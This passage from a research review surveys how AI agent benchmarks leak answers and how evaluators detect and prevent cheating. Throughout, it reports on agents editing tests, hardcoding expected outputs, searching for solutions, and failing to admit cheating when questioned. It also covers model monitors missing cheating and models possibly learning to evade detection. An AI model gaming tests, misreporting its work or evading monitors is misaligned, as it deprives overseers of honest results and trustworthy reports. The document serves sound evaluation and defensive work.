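*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid using the real tests until final scoring. The system starts with a task's instructions and input files, then has a research agent search public documentation, code and papers for useful methods. A second search looks for facts to test against, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset, values a person could calculate by hand for a small input, and results published elsewhere.

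A separate model turns these facts into substitute tests, and the optimiser revises its skill up to three times to pass them. The system then uses the last version rather than selecting the best one. The real tests and solutions are never in the container where this happens.

An optimiser that searches the web may find a task's answer online, just as an agent may during a scored run. Yan and colleagues remove the benchmark's name from every query and tell the model that writes the queries not to include the approach to the solution. This filter should keep the search away from the benchmark's own pages, but it would not exclude the original source of a task, such as the bug report or paper that the task's author adapted.

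According to the audit of the system, the real tests never run while it builds skills, but the same passage also mentions a single pass-or-fail bit from those tests, which the system uses when it requests deeper substitute tests. If that bit exists, the design is closer to CoEvoSkills than to one with no oracle.

Opus 4.6 scored 43.6% on SkillsBench with these skills, against 44.5% with human-written ones and 25.5% with none. The result for GPT-5.2 was similar. Opus scored 23.9% with skills it wrote in one pass from its own knowledge, with no tests or research, so skills written without feedback didn't help.

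The substitute tests were a weak guide to the real ones:

| | Real tests passed | Real tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute tests passed | 33 tasks | 25 tasks |
| Substitute tests failed | 8 tasks | 18 tasks |

The two agreed on 51 of 84 tasks (60.7%). Always predicting failure would have been right on 43 (51.2%). In 12 of the 25 cases where success was wrongly predicted, the output was nearly right and passed most of the real tests. In another 11, it had the right form but was only partly correct, for example a valid file with wrong numbers.

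An optimiser can overfit to substitute tests just as it can to real ones. Yan and colleagues varied the maximum number of revisions on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning. The average score was 82.7% with a maximum of three, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. It was 81.6% with no skill, so the agent scored worse after the longer searches than it had at the start.

### Whether the checks touch the reported tasks

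All four systems that write skills use SkillsBench, so they can be roughly compared. The rows for Zhang and colleagues, *SkillEvolver*, and Yan and colleagues use Opus 4.6, and the row for Kang and Wen uses GPT-5.4 mini.

| Study | Real results from the reported task | No skill | Human-written skill | Learned skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to five checks | 30.6 | 53.5 | 71.1 |
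| Kang and Wen | Scores for up to nine new skills | 29.9 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| *SkillEvolver* | None, because it practises on a copy | 29.9 | 43.6 | 56.9 |
| Yan and colleagues | None, or one pass-or-fail bit | 25.5 | 44.5 | 43.6 |

The two systems that checked their skills against the reported task's own tests beat the human-written skills by 17.6 and 21.1 points. SkillEvolver, which never used the original task, beat them by 13.3 points, and OpenSkill scored slightly below them. We would expect this order if checking skills on the reported tasks inflates the result.

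The pattern is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues also gave the optimiser background documents, which raised the score from 30.6% to 42.4% even without a skill. The studies ran different subsets of the benchmark, and their scores for human-written skills differ by up to 12 points, so other details of the set-ups clearly affect the scores.

Withholding the test code makes it harder to copy expected values into a skill, but the score still doesn't measure performance on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues, like Kang and Wen, report results on their search sets, since the tests that guided each skill also graded it. That is fine if the goal is to complete these particular tasks by any means. Showing that the skill will help with other tasks of the same kind requires testing it on tasks that weren't used to build it.

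Zhang and colleagues tested whether their skills transfer to other models, and found that skills written by Opus raised the scores of six others by 35 to 44 points. They attribute these gains to reusable task structure. But the other models attempted the same tasks, so skills containing the finished answers would also have worked for all six. The result shows that the skills don't depend on one model, but leaves open whether they generalise to other tasks.

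### What restriction costs

Zhang and colleagues also ran their system without substitute tests, so that the optimiser received only pass-or-fail results from the real tests, up to five times. The score was 41.1%, no better than the 42.4% from the background documents alone. Each of these figures comes from a single run on 85 tasks and has a standard error of about 5 points, but the full system's 71.1% is far above both. The substitute tests gave the optimiser information about what to fix that a pass-or-fail result lacks, and they did so without exposing the real tests.

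Lee and colleagues' optimiser likewise did much better when it could read trajectories. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, however, the optimisers rarely used the most detailed records available. Only 7 of 111 runs requested detailed traces, 16 times in all. The optimisers did see which development tasks had failed, which may have been enough. Those that spent more of their effort reading evaluation output tended to gain less, but weaker optimisers may spend more time reading, so the correlation doesn't show that traces are useless.

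In *SkillEvolver*, the version of Anthropic's skill-creator that read the training copy's tests and solution gained 4.0 points over no skill. Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 3.5 points for a version that graded its own drafts, and Yan and colleagues reported 9.2. In this rough comparison, access to the tests and solution gave skill-creator no visible advantage, though the other two versions worked on the original tasks, which is easier than working on altered copies.

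Limiting what an optimiser can see seems to hurt results most when it leaves the optimiser with no explanation of its failures. Substitute tests or trajectories from training tasks can provide that explanation without access to the oracle for any task that will be scored.

### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

Even a strict barrier protects only the tasks behind it. How different those tasks must be from the training tasks depends on what the developer wants to claim. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues set out this argument in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), and distinguish four levels of generality:

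| Claim about the agent | What must be held out |
|---|---|
| It handles more cases like those it was built on | New cases from the same source |
| It does one task under changing conditions | Cases from a different source |
| It handles a whole domain, such as web browsing | Entire tasks within the domain |
| It is a general-purpose agent | Entire domains |

A result at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. For example, if a developer claims that an agent can use any website but tests it only on new requests for the same shopping site, the agent can score well with rules that apply only to that site.

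Wang, Ge and colleagues reported a Meta-Harness result in which a gain on Python bugs did not carry over to Terminal-Bench. The result supports the claim that the harness fixes more Python bugs, but not the broader claim that it is a better agent for command-line work.

The court-form task can be read in the same way. The copy and the original both involve filling in a PDF from a written description, and the learned skill failed as a general skill for doing that. If SkillEvolver had practised on the same small-claims form with other people's cases, the skill would probably have included the questions that need a "no", and new cases on that form would have been a fair test of it. A skill limited to that form would be general enough for a law office that files nothing else. A company selling a tool for filling in any form would need to hold out whole forms, including some from subject areas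 that the developers had never used.

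## Protecting and auditing the scored run

Restrictions during development don't protect the scored run, so the evaluator also has to secure that run and keep a record that others can check.

### Protective steps in the order of a run

| Step | Leak it closes | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Remove later history, leftover files and other copies of the answer | The agent finds the fix inside its container | A crude cleanup also deletes the older history that an engineer would use |
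| Restrict the network | The agent downloads the fix or a write-up | The agent loses documentation and may be unable to install packages |
| Keep the tests and grader in a separate environment | The agent reads or alters them | Few costs for a patch, but hard to do when the result is a running system |
| Add the tests only after the agent stops | The agent fits its work to the tests | The agent can't run acceptance tests that an engineer might have |
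| Store the trajectory outside the agent's reach | None by itself, but it helps reviewers find leaks that remain | Almost none |

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing version histories, deleting files and correcting configuration files that give away a solution. The evaluator can then search the finished container for lines that occur only in the reference solution. This search would have found the readable copy of the repository in the Ansible task, but it would miss a fix in Git's history because Git stores that history in compressed form.

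CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install packages. On security challenges, they also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers in a public database. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, while its security evaluations allow package installation and access to approved sites. Installing packages can expose an answer. For example, o3 installed a library's newest release and read the corrected code. A package server that offers only versions from before the fix would prevent this without taking the evaluation offline.

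In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), each agent works in its own container with no network access. After the container stops, the host machine copies the agent's files and runs the hidden tests on the copy in fresh containers. The agent's programs have ended by then, so they can't read the tests.

Moving the agent's result to another machine for testing works well when the result is a set of files. A configured server, as in some Terminal-Bench tasks, may not work after the move. The tests then have to run in the agent's own container, where anything the agent changed is still in place.

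If an agent needs some visible tests, CAISI suggests adding hidden tests that check different values. An agent that hardcoded the visible answers would fail the hidden tests.

Ghosh's host machine also records every action in a log kept outside the container, because an agent that can write to its own transcript could change what a reviewer reads. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the transcript once removed two actions that were still in the outside log. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript in a 40-run pilot, so the separate log is mainly a precaution.

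### Looking for flaws before agents do

An evaluator can follow all five steps and still make a mistake in one of them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for such mistakes before a benchmark is used. BenchJack maps how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks and checks the design against eight classes of flaw. It then tries to get a high score without doing the work, and a successful attempt proves that the flaw matters.

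BenchJack audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues then alternated between attacking and repairing four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds of repair, BenchJack found no remaining exploits in two of the four, though a stronger attacker might.

These figures describe what an agent could do, so they don't measure how far published scores are inflated. The audit is still useful because a repair made before release protects every later score, whereas a reviewer who finds cheating afterwards has to correct submissions one at a time.

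Wang, Li and colleagues also turned their eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published an earlier checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, that covers grading mistakes as well as security. They found that faults in task setup or grading can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a set of tasks that involve exploiting known software vulnerabilities, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%.

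### What agents do when they can see the tests

Hiding the tests makes a task less like ordinary software work, where engineers can usually run them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures what agents do with visible tests by using tests that contradict the task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification.

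They altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each in two ways:

- In the one-off version, they changed the expected result of one test.
- In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a second one that demands a different result for the same input.

For the SWE-bench tasks, both the reference solution and an empty patch were confirmed to fail the altered tests. The main instructions told agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that follows these instructions scores 0%.

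GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected value.

Zhong and colleagues then varied what agents could do with the tests in the SWE-bench tasks.

| Access to the tests | Passes on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
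|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent, such as GPT-5's 54% | High |
| Read only | Fewer, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Read-only tests preserve honest performance but don't stop an agent from writing code for one particular test. Hiding the tests prevents that almost completely, but performance on the original tasks is lower. Part of that drop may come from faulty tests rather than lost ability, because those tests require details that the issue omits, such as the name `get_annotation`, which an agent could learn by reading them.

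The rates in *ImpossibleBench* also don't measure inflation in SWE-bench scores, because the standard benchmark hides its tests and most of its tasks have an honest solution.

Two other changes reduced cheating without hiding anything. Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting contest problems from 92% to 1%. Averaged over the models, letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised honest performance on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

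### Newer models

Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models on impossible tasks. Ghosh used the altered contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification.

| Model | Cheating rate, Ghosh | Cheating rate, Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
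| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 100% |

Sonnet 5.5's cheating rate differed widely between the two studies, so such a rate describes a model in a particular setup. Ozer and Nti's agents submitted a report with their work, and Opus and Sonnet used it to point out the contradictory test in 238 of 240 runs. Ghosh's runs had no report and ended as soon as a submission passed, which may have made cheating more likely.

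Some of this cheating reflects unclear instructions. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They then added a sentence telling agents to prioritise the specification, leave any test that contradicted it failing, and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs with that sentence. But confusion can't be the whole explanation. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of the 467 cheating runs under the original instructions, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly.

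OpenAI's latest models also appear to respect limits better on a different kind of test. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked systems outside the authorised target in 48% of cases on difficult or impossible hacking tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the test covers the ways an agent would actually cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that lead to reference answers and records whether agents follow them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer OpenAI and Google models, and acted on fewer of those they found. A low score means only that an agent did not use the planted clues. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in bad behaviour could be worrying, because models may have learned to evade detection.

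### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions are easier to add than a new environment, and Dreadnode tested how effective they are. Kouremetis and colleagues ran their 22 models with the baseline prompt and with two warnings. The standard warning told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the evaluation's own files. The severe one added that the evaluation was monitored, listed four kinds of forbidden action and threatened automatic failure.

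| Prompt | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Clean passes | Cheated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 132 | 78 |
| Standard warning | 18.6% | 174 | 30 |
| Severe warning | 8.5% | 174 | 11 |

The middle row covers 21 models because one model's runs ended before it had properly attempted the tasks. The percentages include both failed and successful attempts to cheat.

The severe warning cut attempts by about three quarters, and the number of clean passes rose, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass. The remaining attempts shifted from web searches toward looking for answers in the evaluation's own infrastructure, so an evaluator who warns agents about the web still has to secure the container.

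Kouremetis and colleagues found that warnings also affected models differently, increasing cheating in four of them. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 of 23 challenges with no warning, 16 with the standard warning and none with the severe one.

A strict rule can also discourage legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes with the standard warning and 14 with the severe one. Chance could explain part of the difference, but an agent might also interpret the severe warning too broadly, because it forbids reading flag files directly and a legitimate attack on the target often ends by reading one.

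CAISI had a similar problem with CVE-Bench, where its prompt banned looking up any further details of a vulnerability. CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target program's source code, since human researchers do that. It rewrote the rule to allow such downloads while still banning published analyses and attack code. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed transcripts.

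### Reading the trajectories

Reviewers can catch some of the cheating that these measures fail to prevent, but few teams have time to read every transcript. Dreadnode's 1,518 runs averaged about 111 messages. CAISI therefore has several language models review each transcript and combines their verdicts. Its developers started with models that flagged too much, such as any use of the internet, and then had people sort the results and narrow the criteria.

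The reviewing models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. A reviewer who knows the intended solution can more easily recognise when an agent has reached the answer another way. Reference solutions therefore help auditors, but they can also inflate scores if agents find them. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share them on request instead of posting them openly.

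Kouremetis and colleagues used four stages:

1. A language model reads the whole transcript and classifies the agent's actions.
2. A program searches for suspicious patterns, such as a competition's name in a web query.
3. The model looks again at anything that only the program flagged.
4. A person settles the remaining disagreements and checks uncertain verdicts.

The program was added because the model tended to overlook evidence buried in transcripts of more than 100 messages. It flags a command that reads a flag file even when the command is part of a legitimate attack on the target, but the later stages remove these false alarms.

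A reviewer who reads one trajectory at a time can easily miss some evidence. An unexplained filename may look like a lucky guess in a single trajectory, but not if the agent seems to know in advance what to write across many tasks. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces Meerkat, a tool that searches whole collections of trajectories. It groups similar trajectories, then gives the groups to an agent that compares them, reads the suspicious ones closely and scores each trajectory.

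On collections of up to 100 trajectories from *ImpossibleBench*, Meerkat was consistently but modestly better than a model that judged each trajectory separately. An agent without Meerkat's grouping often failed on the larger collections. On Cybench, Meerkat found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking as earlier audits.

Meerkat also examined 364 trajectories from ForgeCode, then first on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with 81.8%, and found answers in ForgeCode's instruction files. Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that referred to such a file with those of the next-best submission using the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode in 14th place. The files clearly contained the exact graded answers for only two tasks, so the ten-point correction may be too large.

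Terminal-Bench's maintainers have made trajectory review part of their submission rules:

- Each passing run must come with a trajectory in a standard format.
- An automated judge reviews all of these runs.
- A run that involved reward hacking scores zero.
- If the submitter cheated, the maintainers take down the whole submission.
- Submitters can challenge a finding.

The maintainers also plan to publish the judge so that teams can check their runs before submitting. This helps an honest team find an accidental leak, but a dishonest one could use the judge as a test oracle, rerunning it without limit and revising the agent until the judge no longer flags its runs.

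### Missed cases and false alarms

Model reviewers miss more cheating in complex code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of cheating runs on contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In one missed case, the agent was asked to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings. The altered test required the old name to take priority, so the agent gave it priority and said it was preserving backward compatibility. The reviewing model accepted the change, although it defeated the purpose of the task.

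Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating on security tasks tried to cheat. When questioned, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

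Missed cheating raises a score, and wrongly flagging honest passes lowers it. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, 40 of them by cheating, and a judge catches 24 of those 40 but wrongly flags 9 of the 360 honest passes.

| Treatment | Passes that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 400 | 80.0% |
| Judge's findings, without appeals | 367 | 73.4% |
| After nine successful appeals | 376 | 75.2% |
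| Perfect audit | 360 | 72.0% |

Appeals are fair to the submitter, but here they move the score further from the correct one, because submitters have reason to challenge false alarms but not to report missed cases. Publishing the trajectories lets outsiders look for the missed cases. The SWE-bench project hosts logs from its leaderboard entries, and readers used them to assess which results were affected by the leak through later repository history.

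How evaluators score flagged runs can matter more than errors in detecting cheating. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

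### Answers that were there before the run

Meerkat could find ForgeCode's instruction files because the trajectories referred to them, but trajectories may contain no trace of answers in compiled code, such as OB-1's encrypted solutions.

An auditor needs the artifact as well as the trajectory to find such answers. Submitters could give the maintainers the exact prompts, skills, memory files and code they used, with a cryptographic hash to show that nobody changed them later. A search of these files would still miss encrypted answers and rules fitted to one test.

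Changing the task can expose both stored answers and developers' knowledge of the task. In the database-recovery task `db-wal-recovery`, an auditor could scramble the log with a different key and alter the rows. An agent that still wrote the old values would almost certainly have stored or memorised them. If an agent tried the old key first and then worked out the new one, that would show only that its developers knew the task.

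*BAITBENCH* (2026) applies a similar idea to machine-learning tasks. It plants a shortcut in the public data but not in the held-out data, then uses the gap between the two scores to judge whether an agent's reported gain came from the shortcut. The auditor has to know in advance which shortcut to remove, but doesn't need to find it in the agent's code.

### Private and newly written tasks

Testing on new tasks protects against an agent using answers it could have stored, downloaded or memorised. ExploitBench tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have already seen the flaws in it, so it built a second version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026.

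| Model | ExploitBench | June to August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The drops of 61 and 73 points are large, but they don't measure how much prior exposure inflated the old scores. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and the announcement includes no reference model that could separate difficulty from prior exposure. The comparison does show that a perfect score on the old set did not carry over to recent flaws.

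Tasks stay new only until someone publishes them or the next models train on them, so a benchmark that depends on unseen tasks needs a steady supply of new ones. Private tasks last longer, but if a model runs only on its provider's servers, the owner must send the tasks there to test it. Keeping tasks private also doesn't prevent the owner from tuning an agent on them.

Ganhotra objects that outsiders can't check results on private company benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal software benchmark and its predecessor 68.5%. It didn't publish results for other companies' models or describe how it chose and checked the tasks. Having an independent evaluator hold the benchmark avoids the conflict of interest in a company testing its own models. CAISI suggests another compromise: the evaluator publishes transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeps the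 rest hidden.

### An audit trail for each score

Ganhotra proposes one norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and report how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what they did to limit leakage, what unstated requirements the tests impose and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Companies would have to provide the same information for their internal benchmarks.

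Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published SWE-Bench Pro scores with footnotes mentioning signs of memorisation. A second score, calculated only on the unaffected tasks, would show readers how much lower the result is on those tasks, which the footnotes don't.

Most of Ganhotra's items concern the benchmark, but oracle access also depends on how a team built and ran its agent, and differences in setup can go unnoticed. CAISI was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it offline, and it learned this only by reading their transcripts.

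A score report should therefore disclose:

- **Development access:** which of the scored tasks, tests, solutions or results the developers and any automated optimiser saw, and how many times they ran the benchmark.
- **The artifact:** the exact version of the prompts, skills, memory and code, or a hash of it if the maintainers hold a private copy.
- **The environment:** what the agent could reach on the network and in the repository's history, and where the tests and grader were during the run.
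- **Attempts:** how many the agent made per task, and whether test results decided which one counted.
- **The audit:** who or what reviewed which trajectories, the estimated rates of missed cases and false alarms, and where others can read the trajectories.
- **Flagged runs:** how many there were, and the score with and without them.
- **New tasks:** the agent's score on tasks that nobody used in development, next to the score of a simple reference agent on the same tasks.
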